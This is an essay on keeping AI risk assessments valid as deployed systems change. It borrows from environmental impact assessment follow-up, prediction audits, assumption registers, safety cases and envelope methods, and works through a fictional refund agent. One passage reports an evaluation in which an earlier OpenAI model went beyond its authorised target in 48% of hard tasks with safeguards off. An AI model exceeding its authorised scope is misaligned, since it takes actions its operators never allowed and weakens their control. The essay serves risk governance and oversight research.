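# Keeping risk assessments valid for AI systems that change after deployment

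## How deployed AI systems change, and why environmental assessment is a precedent

In a risk assessment, the developer or deployer of an AI system records, before release, what harm the system could cause, how likely that harm is, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Assessors reach these judgements mostly by testing. They give the system tasks, try to provoke it into misbehaving, count how often its safeguards hold, and infer from the results what will happen in real use.

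An AI product today is a model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, together with the software and rules around it, including written instructions, tools, permissions, filters and spending limits. A risk assessment covers only the assessed version, which is the exact combination of model, tools, safeguards and uses that the assessors examined. They estimate P(harm | assessed version), the probability of harm given that combination. After a change, customers face P(harm | current version). The two probabilities may well be equal, but someone has to check the current version to find out.

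In a fictional example with invented figures, a retailer deploys a refund agent, an AI system that acts through software tools as well as writing text. It reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, then pays, declines or passes the case to a member of staff. It handles one million tasks a month. Before launch, the retailer's assessors concluded that it would make a wrong payout (money to someone with no right to it, or the wrong amount) in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, or fewer than 100 times a month. The managers accepted that risk. The assessment covered one model from an outside supplier, one set of instructions, a tool for reading the order database, a tool for paying refunds of up to $200, a fraud filter on every payout, and customers in one country writing about goods the retailer sold itself.

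### Five ways an assessment goes out of date

Most obviously, a deployed system changes when its supplier retrains, tunes or replaces the model, which suppliers do all the time. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests. Its *Results* page has 38 entries from 14 providers for the period from 9 June to 20 November 2026, or more than three a fortnight. Some entries are new builds of a model that kept its name. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 test in September, and a build whose name differs only by the suffix 1017 scored 78.1% in October. The difference of about five points suggests that the two builds behave differently, though it is no evidence either way about how they handle refunds. A retailer whose contract specified only "V4.1 Flash" could end up running a model it had never tested.

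A system can also change when the model stays the same but its affordances expand. Affordances are what a model can act on in a given setting, such as tools, permissions, memory and computing time. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the same mistakes cost more. If it also lets the agent change delivery addresses, the agent can make mistakes that the assessors had no reason to consider.

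Users and uses also shift, often without anyone deciding that they should. An overall error rate is an average across kinds of task, each weighted by its share of the traffic, so it moves when the shares move. Suppose the refund agent errs in 1 in 20,000 of the cases its assessors had in mind, which is comfortably inside the limit and comes to 50 wrong payouts a month. The retailer's website then begins to carry goods from independent sellers, each with its own returns policy, and complaints about those goods grow to 5% of the traffic. If the agent errs in 1 in 500 of the new cases, the month looks like this:

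950,000 ÷ 20,000 + 50,000 ÷ 500 = 47.5 + 100 = about 148 wrong payouts.

The retailer has exceeded its own limit by almost half, although the agent is no worse at the work its assessors tested. This kind of gradual change in a system's behaviour, inputs or uses is called drift, and it can happen whether or not anyone has altered the system.

The refund agent's surroundings can also change. Fraudsters may find a wording that gets a refund through and share it. Customers may hand their complaints to their own AI agents, which can try hundreds of phrasings with almost no effort. The department that runs the fraud filter may loosen it because it was holding up honest customers, without knowing that the refund agent's assessors were relying on it. Attackers particularly undermine a claim like "fewer than 1 in 10,000", because the assessors measured that rate on ordinary complaints, while an attacker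 looks for the rare complaint that makes the agent fail and sends it again.

An assessment can also go out of date when somebody builds a better test, even if the system and its surroundings have not changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, describes an evaluation that the company designed after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation sets a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that customers were already using, did so 48% of the time with its production safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% result does not prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol, since customers use that model with the safeguards on. But anyone who had relied on the model itself to stay within its instructions would now have to rely much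 more on the safeguards, and would need to know how well those had been tested.

### The same weights with different scores

A model with unchanged weights can perform very differently after someone adjusts the software around it. The best current evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then win in as few moves as possible.

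To play, a model needs a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that sets which tools it can reach, what information it keeps between requests and how its context is managed. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The standard harness is minimal, is the same for every company's model, and carries forward only the notes that the model itself saves. The provider adapter uses the memory features that a model's own developer designed for it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon fell further, from 97.5% to 49.8%. ARC Prize's results page lists only the 100.00% score for GPT-6.2, so anyone who copied it into a risk assessment would also need to record which harness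 produced it.

OpenAI had worked out part of the reason in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol got an oddly low score with the standard harness of the time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not its plans, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest parts of it too. OpenAI's staff switched on two general settings, one to keep the reasoning and another, compaction, to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

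ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses to think before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
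| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter. An assessor who had tested extra computing time on one harness would therefore have learned little about its effect on the other, and would have been wrong to study memory and computing time separately and add up the results. On the standard harness, the model even scored higher with no reasoning effort than with a low level of it. At maximum effort, the stronger combination, which used the adapter, cost about $17,000 to run, while the standard harness cost about $26,000.

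ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, handle the combat rules, model the patrols, and check its predictions against what it observed. The testers had granted only one permission, to execute code, and Astra used it to make four tools that nobody had listed. This makes it hard to keep a complete list of a system's tools.

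OpenAI and ARC Prize did not at first agree on which score was fair. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare different companies' models, while OpenAI recommends testing with the settings that its own products use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or filled with knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer. A leaderboard needs a rule of that kind, but a risk assessor can use a simpler one and test the configuration that customers will get, along with any stronger one they could easily put together. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already used both memory settings, so the low score came from a set-up that users of those products did not have.

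The 30-point gap on puzzles shows that a change of harness cannot be assumed too minor to need checking. These results do not measure harm, however, or predict any particular change in wrong payouts. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself warns that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Environmental impact assessment and its follow-up

Planners of dams, mines and motorways have faced a similar problem for half a century. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which created environmental impact statements in 1970, required federal agencies to study the likely effects of major projects before approving them. Many other countries adopted the practice, known as environmental impact assessment (EIA). *Exploring the Dimensions of EIA Follow-up* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2004) defines it as a process for taking account of a proposed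 action's potential environmental consequences during planning, design, decision-making and implementation. Typically, officials first decide whether a project needs an assessment (screening) and which effects it should cover (scoping). Specialists then record the state of the environment before work starts (the baseline), predict how the project will affect it, and propose ways to reduce the damage. They report their findings in an environmental impact statement (EIS). The authority reads the statement and either approves the project, usually with conditions, or refuses it.

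An EIS is conditional in the same way as the retailer's assessment. It contains predictions about how a particular design will affect a particular river, and these may no longer hold if the builders change the design or a dry decade changes the river. Morrison-Saunders and Arts point out that protecting the environment depends on the actual effects rather than the predicted ones, and that without a later check nobody will know what the assessment achieved.

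That later check is follow-up. The International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body, published a set of best-practice principles for it in May 2022, which Morrison-Saunders and Arts (2024), in *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles*, reprint and explain. The principles define follow-up as "Understanding the outcomes of projects or plans subject to impact assessment" and divide it into five elements. A dam on a salmon river can illustrate all of them:

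- Monitoring is the collection of data, for instance an annual count of the fish that get past the dam.
- Evaluation means comparing the data with a standard, an objective or the original prediction. Did as many fish get through as the EIS forecast?
- Management covers the decisions and actions that follow, such as releasing more water in the migration season.
- Engagement and communication means telling the people concerned, here perhaps fishing communities and Indigenous peoples, and also listening to them, since they may notice things that the count misses.
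- Governance is the set of arrangements that makes the rest possible: who counts the fish, who pays, and who can order the release of water.

Morrison-Saunders and Arts listed only four elements in their 2004 paper, and governance was not among them. Adding it later seems sensible, because a dam company can count fish for years without any effect if nobody has a duty to act on the results.

The refund agent needs the same things. Someone has to audit a sample of payouts, compare the error rate with 1 in 10,000, and cut the refund limit if the rate is too high. Customers need a way to report mistakes. And the retailer has to decide in advance whether the manager responsible for customer satisfaction can overrule the one responsible for losses.

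Fifteen principles sit under the five elements, and several apply directly to software. Planning for follow-up should start while assessors are still deciding what to study, and follow-up should continue for the life of the project. Those responsible should set clear performance criteria in advance and state who is accountable and what the consequences of non-compliance are. They should publish their arrangements and findings. They should also account for cumulative effects, meaning the combined burden from every source of stress in a region, not just the project under study. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is probably the combined effect of many companies' agents acting on the same customers or markets at once, which no single retailer would see in its own logs.

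The principles state what experienced practitioners consider good follow-up. Morrison-Saunders and Arts drew the accompanying advice from a panel of 13 specialists and a conference workshop, so it has the authority of long practice. But it does not measure how often anyone manages to do these things, or how much they help.

One of the principles is that follow-up should support adaptive management, which the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues set out in a 1978 book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*. They objected to treating assessment as a single forecast before approval. Ecosystems behave in unexpected ways, so managers should expect some of their predictions to fail and organise the work so that they learn from the failures. In practice, managers state an objective, write down what they expect an action to do, take the action, monitor the results, compare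 them with the expectation, adjust, and repeat the cycle. Morrison-Saunders and Arts distinguish this from merely "managing adaptively", by which they mean learning from mistakes as they happen to turn up. In adaptive management, managers deliberately set up the monitoring and the comparison. Agencies have promised this cycle much more often than they have completed it.

Suppose the retailer wants to raise the refund limit from $200 to $500. An adaptive manager would first write down a prediction, for example that wrong payouts will stay below 1 in 10,000, then raise the limit for a tenth of customers and audit the results. A tenth of the traffic is 100,000 tasks a month, so the prediction allows fewer than ten wrong payouts a month. With numbers that small, chance could easily hide a real increase, so the manager should run the trial for several months before extending the higher limit to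 more customers.

AI governance has begun to adopt some of these methods. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary 2025 code for developers of general-purpose AI, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter agree to justify to the EU AI Office, in a Model Report, why a model's risks are acceptable, and to revisit that justification in circumstances the Code specifies.

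### Where the comparison is weak

A dam changes slowly. It takes years to design and may operate for a century, so a study that takes a year to write can stay useful for a long time. Software teams make changes every week. If the retailer had to repeat its whole assessment after each one, the assessors would never catch up, and staff would probably stop telling them about changes. AI developers therefore need to be able to apply what they borrow from EIA quickly and with little effort to most changes, and keep the slow version for the few that deserve it.

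A dam also stays in one place, so monitors know which river to check and people downstream know whose dam it is. The refund agent runs in many copies at once, and a flaw appears in all of them at the same time. The people it harms are scattered and don't know each other. No single customer would be able to see a hundred wrong payouts among a million tasks, and some of the recipients would not want to report them. Scale does have one advantage for monitoring. A river may offer one salmon migration a year to observe, while the retailer gets a million new observations every month. A sudden doubling of the error rate could show up within weeks, provided that someone is checking payouts against the right answer.

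Another difference is that AI systems can face opponents who adapt to them. Environmental monitors deal with droughts, bad data and sometimes evasive companies, but the ecosystems they study don't deliberately work against them. Fraudsters look for weaknesses in a retailer's refund system and adjust when the retailer does, which makes a forecast based on last year's conditions less reliable.

The law also differs. In EIA, a public authority must normally approve a project before construction begins, and Morrison-Saunders and Arts note that follow-up usually becomes formal at that point, ideally as a legal condition of approval. The fictional retailer approved its own agent and no outside body attached conditions, so the retailer made any promise to monitor the agent only to itself.

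Software's clearest advantage is that changes to it are easier to reverse. Removing a dam is a major engineering project, while the retailer can restore last week's version of its agent in minutes. This should make adaptive management easier for AI than for rivers, because a trial that goes wrong is easy to stop. But a rollback restores only the software. It does not recover money wrongly paid out or make fraudsters forget what they learned, and a developer cannot recall copies of model weights it has published. The surroundings may also have changed since the assessors last examined the restored version, so even the original refund agent, restored exactly, could be less safe than they estimated.

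## Writing predictions and assumptions that can be checked later

Researchers who checked the predictions in old environmental impact statements often could not tell what the writers had predicted. Many forecasts gave no figure, date or unit of measurement. The retailer with the refund agent has done better by giving a number, "fewer than 1 in 10,000", but it still has to say 1 in 10,000 of what, who will count, and which assumptions have to stay true.

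### Three audits of environmental predictions

US federal agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements in the decade after NEPA became law. Paul Culhane's conference paper in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987) reports a fieldwork check of forecasts in 29 of them. He chose the 29 from a random sample of 150 filed between 1974 and 1978, and they covered water projects, public lands, highways, buildings and energy. His team found 1,105 forecasts in them and tried to check 239 against existing records and 120 interviews. Adequate numerical data existed for only 53% of the 239, so the team judged many of the others from documents and what people told them.

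Culhane rated 65 of the 239 impacts (27%) as close to the forecast, and another four as complicated but basically as predicted. Another 64 fell within the range of forecasts too vague to be wrong. Only 15 clearly contradicted the forecast. Most of the rest were larger or smaller than forecast, or too faint to detect in the data.

Shepard Park, a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, shows how a forecast could succeed by being vague. According to its statement, the school system had enough capacity for the extra pupils. The local school had about 300 pupils at the time and had once had almost 600, so, as Culhane pointed out, the forecast allowed for anything from a fall in enrolment to a doubling. According to another statement, for houses next to a police firing range in Virginia, there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". That forecast was specific enough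 to be clearly proved badly wrong in April 1983, when some military police put a few dozen stray bullets into the houses and yards.

Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact statements covered only testable numerical predictions. He scored each prediction by how close it came to the measured result. Average accuracy was 44%, but it fell to 33% where the impact was worse than predicted. The lower figure is more worrying for safety because it shows that forecasters were less accurate when they underestimated the harm.

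Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 UK projects. They could audit 488 of these, and judged 383 (79%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not audit the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the prediction depended on timing.

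The figures of 27%, 44% and 79% measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Culhane's figure is a share of all the impacts he examined, including those with vague forecasts. Buckley's is an average distance between predicted and actual numbers, so it does not mean that 44% of the predictions were right. Wood and colleagues' figure is a share of only the predictions they could check. Their 383 successes make up 44% of all 865 predictions, but the match with Buckley's figure is a coincidence. Culhane's figure also depends on definitions. It would have been 63% if he had counted as successes the vague, obvious and not-yet-due forecasts, along with cases where the writers forecast no impact and none appeared.

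The American and British audits both found that a large share of the predictions could not be properly checked, and that assessors seldom missed an impact altogether. Culhane's team found three wholly unanticipated impacts, and Wood and colleagues found six. Missed impacts may not be as rare with AI. People had built many dams and highways before 1974, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself four tools that ARC Prize's testers had not listed.

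Culhane also found that agencies mostly kept their promises to reduce damage. Forecasts about controversial impacts were the least accurate, averaging 2.29 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.80 for the whole sample. Assessors probably need to word the claims that people already dispute most carefully.

### What a checkable claim contains

Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts contained a number, and more than half had no unit of measurement. Only one gave a numerical probability. For most of the others, Culhane's team had to infer the writers' confidence from words such as "will" and "could".

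One of the better forecasts concerned rock blasting in a shipping channel near Boston, close to some petroleum tanks. The US Army Corps of Engineers promised that no blast would shake the nearest building on shore at more than 0.5 inches per second, and hired a consultant to measure every blast. On 36 days of blasting, only three readings exceeded 0.23. One blast registered 0.53, which Culhane rounded down to 0.5, counting the promise as kept. That seems fair, since the contractor measured 0.52 when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor in the same house. But Culhane decided this after seeing the result, and the Corps could have removed the doubt by stating beforehand how it would round.

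A claim that someone else can check later needs a quantity, a threshold, a population, a period, a method of measurement and a baseline. Suppose the retailer's assessors had first written, "The refund agent has a low risk of making significant errors." Nobody could ever show that to be false. They could replace it with a claim made up of these parts (the baseline figure is invented, like the others in this example):

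| Requirement | The refund agent's claim |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Wrong payouts as a share of all tasks, where a wrong payout is money to someone with no right to it, or the wrong amount |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Population | Complaints from customers in the launch country about goods the retailer sold itself |
| Period | Each calendar month of the first year |
| Method | Two staff separately compare a random sample of tasks with the order records and the refund policy, and a third settles disagreements |
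| Baseline | 3 in 10,000 for human staff in the six months before launch, measured in the same way |

Defining a quantity usually causes more trouble than choosing the number. In 1975 the US National Park Service proposed 115,807 acres of Grand Teton National Park as wilderness. It later raised the figure to 122,604 acres and managed the land as wilderness, but Congress never designated it. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether "wilderness" means land managed as wilderness or land designated by Congress. The retailer will have the same argument over goodwill refunds, which break the written policy but which a sensible manager would have approved. It is better to settle the definition before launch than during a month when the count is 104.

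The baseline matters because a change after launch may have a cause other than the agent. Peter Duinker, writing in the same Environment Canada volume as Culhane, defined an impact as the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. If a wave of fraud doubles wrong payouts across the industry, the retailer needs to compare the agent's cases with those that staff still handle to find out how much of its own increase the agent caused.

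This claim covers ordinary complaints. Fraudsters choose their wording to get a wrong payout, so a rate measured on a random sample is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. Fraud needs a separate claim that specifies the attacker's effort. For instance, the assessors might predict that three fraud specialists who know the refund policy, working for 40 hours each, will find no wording that produces a wrong payout more than once in ten attempts.

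Duinker's paper "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!" gives an example from New Brunswick, where the provincial government made logging companies keep 60 to 70% of each deer wintering area under suitable tree cover and limit each cut there to ten hectares. Anyone could check whether the companies obeyed, but nobody had forecast how many deer there would be, so nobody could find out whether the rules helped the deer. The retailer could make the same mistake by confirming every month that its fraud filter had run on every payout without checking how much fraud got through.

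Culhane disagreed with Duinker. He argued that Congress required impact statements to make agencies think about consequences and face public scrutiny, not to give evaluators tidy data. He considered the Shepard Park remark about school places sensible, even though it was frustrating to audit. He has a point, because an assessor who has to put a number on everything will invent some of the numbers. Most of an assessment can stay in ordinary prose, but Duinker's rule matters for the few claims that persuaded the managers to accept the risk, because the decision would change if those claims failed.

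Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice may express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", under Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But Measure 4.1 requires the risk tiers they use to decide what is acceptable to be measurable. They must also add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties, with "historical accuracy of similar assessments" given as one example. A developer can know that accuracy only if its earlier assessments made predictions that could turn out wrong, and an estimate of "moderate" is too vague to be checked in this way.

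### Why 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests

A claim can meet all six requirements and still rest on too little evidence. The retailer's assessors need to know how many tests the agent must pass before they can say "fewer than 1 in 10,000" with reasonable confidence.

Suppose the agent's true error rate is p, and each test is an independent draw from the tasks it will meet in use. The chance that it gets one task right is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets n tasks right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessors want a run of successes so long that an agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would manage it by luck no more than 5% of the time:

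0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) = 29,956.

That is about 30,000 tests. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. With 3,000 clean tests, the assessors could claim only that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, which at a million tasks a month would still allow almost a thousand wrong payouts. The 95% means that an agent with an error rate at or above the limit would pass every test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

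A good agent can easily fail such a test. If the refund agent's true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without an error. The assessors could instead allow one failure in about 47,000 tests, or two in about 63,000, but they have to choose the plan before they start. If they keep adding tests until the result looks good, the 5% no longer applies.

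Running 30,000 tests on software takes little work, but checking the answers may take a lot of staff time. If an employee needs three minutes to decide whether a payout was right, checking 30,000 tests takes 1,500 hours. If the checkers miss half of the wrong payouts, the retailer needs twice as many tests to support the same claim.

The derivation holds only if the tests resemble real use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to biased data and to the assumptions that tests are independent and that conditions stay the same. If the assessors have a language model reword each of 300 real complaints 100 times, the resulting 30,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 300 would, because an agent that understands one version of a complaint will probably understand the others.

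The mix of tasks matters just as much. Once independent sellers' goods make up 5% of complaints, and the system wrongly pays out on 1 in 500 of those, a random sample of 30,000 tasks would include about 1,500 of the new cases and, on average, three wrong payouts. The same number of tests drawn from last year's complaints would include none of the new cases, and could show no errors while the live system was making 148 wrong payouts a month.

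A case study by Lee and colleagues, an Australian research team, shows how little a small sample can establish. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders. Nobody knew the correct scores, so the team compared pairs of reviewers instead. In 200 synthetic cases, the average inconsistency was 2.8% between an AI model and a human and 3.0% between two humans. This may support the claim they set out to make, that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one within a margin of 5%. They also call it slightly better, but the 0.2-point difference is equivalent to less than half a case in 200, which is no basis for choosing between the two arrangements. Because the cases were synthetic, the figures also do not show how either pair would handle real tenders.

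For very rare and serious harms, this kind of testing becomes impractical, since a limit of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million clean tests. Assessors can sometimes base the claim on a control instead. If the payment tool rejects every refund above $200, the agent cannot pay out $2,000 in a single refund, however badly it misjudges the complaint. A few tests of the tool and a reading of its code may support that claim better than a million refund tasks would. The claim depends on nobody changing the tool, and the assessors should record that assumption.

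### Keeping a register of assumptions

The Corps of Engineers deepened the same channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it. Its economists assumed that the same tonnage would arrive in fewer, deeper ships, and most of the project's expected economic benefit came from this change. Before the work, 30 to 50 ships a year with a draft of 30 feet or more used the channel. In 1978–81, after the work, only 15 to 25 a year did. The main customer for deep tankers, a power station with its own wharf, had closed at about the time the Corps finished digging. The engineers dug the channel to the planned depth, but the forecast failed because it also depended on an assumption about another organization's business.

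An assumption register is a list of the things that must stay true for an assessment's conclusions to hold. In the Boston case, one line would have read "the power station stays open". To be of any use, each entry needs to name the conclusion that depends on it, an observable sign that it has failed, and someone who will look for that sign. The refund agent's register might begin like this:

| Assumption | Conclusion that depends on it | Sign of failure | Who checks |
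|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier runs the build that the assessors tested | Error rate below 1 in 10,000 | A new build number in the logs | Engineering |
| Complaints concern goods the retailer sold itself | Error rate below 1 in 10,000 | Other sellers' goods exceed 1% of complaints | Marketplace manager |
| The fraud filter checks every payout at the tested setting | Estimated losses to fraud | Any change of setting, or a payout without a filter record | Fraud department |
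| The payment tool rejects refunds above $200 | Largest possible loss from one payout | A single payout above $200 | Finance |

If the fraud department had been named on the third line, it would at least have had a reason to ask the assessors before loosening the filter.

Assessors can find assumptions to register by asking, for each conclusion, what could make it false even if everyone did their jobs properly. They will never list every assumption, and people would probably ignore a register with 400 entries. An assumption belongs in the register if its failure could change the decision to accept the risk.

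The European Commission's Code of Practice requires something close to this. Under Measure 7.2, a developer that justifies a model's risks in its Model Report must also state "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, the report must also explain the developer's uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. If one of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 occurs, that is a ground for updating the report under Measure 7.6.

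This improves on most of the impact statements that Culhane read, because the developer has to say in advance what would prove its justification wrong. But Measure 7.2 does not require a threshold, a method of measurement or a responsible person for each condition. A developer could write that its justification would fail "if the model's capabilities increased significantly". Like the auditor at Shepard Park, the AI Office would then have to decide whether something had happened when nobody had defined what would count.

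### Safety cases that change with the system

A register records what a conclusion depends on, but not why the evidence supports it. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries set out that reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965.

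One common format consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent makes wrong payouts in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks". The evidence here is 30,000 tests in which checkers found no wrong payouts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the argument is that the assessors drew the tests at random from last month's complaints, next month's will be similar, and the checkers catch nearly all mistakes. Writers are tempted to skip the argument because the evidence seems sufficient. Feakins and colleagues found one AI safety case in which a claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks rested directly on evidence, with no argument. Most of the assumptions that later fail are in the argument, so a reader who sees only the claim and the test results will not know which assumptions to monitor.

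More broadly, they complain that AI researchers tend to write safety cases for the moment of deployment. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout the process, not because the aircraft didn't crash during tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which a company produces the document to approve a decision it has already made.

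In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed that AI developers use dynamic safety cases, which link each claim to live measurements. Lee and colleagues describe the proposal as a partly automated system for revising the safety case over time, based on "checkable safety arguments" and safety performance indicators. The indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that each indicator sets a threshold for a measurement tied to a particular claim, and the claim has failed if the measurement crosses that threshold. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as confirmed wrong payouts, while leading indicators give earlier warning, such as the share of complaints on which the agent reports low confidence.

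Herd and Heinemann also worked out how each new measurement could change the confidence in a claim. Their example is a vision system that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With r successes and s failures, they calculate

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2),

which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. If the system then misses another cone on the road, simply adding it to the count lowers belief from 0.9558 to 0.9554. The longer a system has been tested, the less a new failure moves the figure, which is awkward if the failure is a sign that conditions have changed. They therefore use a different rule, in which periods without a violation raise confidence gradually while a violation moves some of the belief straight to disbelief.

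That makes sense for an alarm, but the output no longer estimates how often the system fails, and they say they chose quick reactions over exact probabilities. They demonstrated the method only in a driving simulator, where the correct answers were known. According to *CUBICS* (2026), most other monitoring systems typically report only whether a constraint has been violated, without estimating the probability of failure. For the refund agent, an alarm should lead somebody to recalculate the error rate, and should not replace that calculation.

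The main objection to all this is the upkeep. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites an air traffic control system whose safety case could run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and notes that creating and maintaining such cases by hand can take several months. Before Cârlan proposed dynamic safety cases, she, Gallina and Soima found in *Safety Case Maintenance* (2021) that companies were still updating safety cases by hand, which was expensive and led to mistakes. They also found that the existing automated methods marked more parts of a safety case as affected by a change than really were. A team that changes its software every week would soon start to ignore such a tool.

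One response is to limit how far each change spreads. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method called ReASSURE, which identifies the parts of a safety case that an update affects and uses cost labels, assigned beforehand, to decide which evidence to renew first. Another response is to have AI do some of the reading. *LLMs as Judges* tested language models as reviewers of safety cases and found them useful assistants, although they sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to act on. The best were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, both long since overtaken. Current models may well do better, but someone would still have to tell them about changes such as the fraud department changing its filter.

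Neither reply settles how well this would work for a general-purpose model with millions of users. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) listed when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment among the questions that still needed research. The retailer's job is easier because its safety case might have only a dozen claims and its register perhaps twenty lines. One person could keep both up to date if the other departments report their changes.

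## Stating in advance which changes the assessment covers

A retailer that keeps a good register will notice when somebody changes the payment tool, but it will have to reassess the agent after each change. It can avoid some of this work by assessing a range of versions at the start. This range, called the assessment's envelope, covers the designs, settings and uses for which the conclusions should hold. The assessors look for the most harmful version in the range and judge that one. If the managers accept its risk, they also accept the risk of every milder version in the range, and staff can switch between these versions without a new assessment.

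In symbols, let h(v) be the expected harm from version v, and let L be the most harm the managers will accept. The assessors need to show that

max h(v) ≤ L, taken over every version v in the envelope.

The inequality is easy to write down, but the assessors have to know which version is the worst. They also have to choose a range that is wide enough to be useful and narrow enough for the worst case to be informative.

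### The worst case at twelve wind farms

Developers of British offshore wind farms apply for permission years before they choose their turbines, so they assess a range of possible designs. Planners call this range a Rochdale envelope, after court cases about a business park in Rochdale. A developer might apply to build up to 300 turbines on either monopiles, which are single wide steel tubes, or jackets, which are frames that each stand on three or four thinner pin piles. Crews usually hammer the piles into the seabed, and the noise disturbs marine mammals. Assessors therefore tend to assume the largest number of turbines, all on jackets, which would take the most days of hammering.

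Sinclair (2026), in *Offshore Wind Farm Cumulative Effects Assessments*, compared these assumptions with what developers built at 12 UK wind farms between 2017 and 2025. Foundation work began on average 6.5 years after the developer submitted the EIA, and by then the plans had changed. On average, the developers installed 49% of the turbines they had assessed and hammered in 12% of the piles. The average for piles is still only about 14% without the two farms that used drilling or suction buckets for their turbines instead of hammering. The choice of foundation explains much of the gap. One developer had assessed 1,440 pin piles for its turbines but hammered in 165 monopiles, or 11% as many. Its EIA also contained a scenario with 225 monopiles, which was much closer to what it built.

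The envelopes were wide enough for the developers, as none of the 12 farms ended up with more turbines or more hammered piles than its EIA had assumed. But the EIAs were a poor guide to what would happen. Adding up the farm-by-farm figures in Sinclair's appendix gives about 6,500 assessed days of hammering, against about 1,000 actual days. (Several of the assessed totals are Sinclair's own estimates, which assume two pin piles a day.) A planner working out how much noise a new wind farm would add to that of its neighbours has to start from the assessed figure, and so may object to a project that would do little harm.

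A wide envelope also makes it harder to notice when things get worse. Crews at all 12 farms could have hammered for twice as many days as they did without exceeding the assessed totals.

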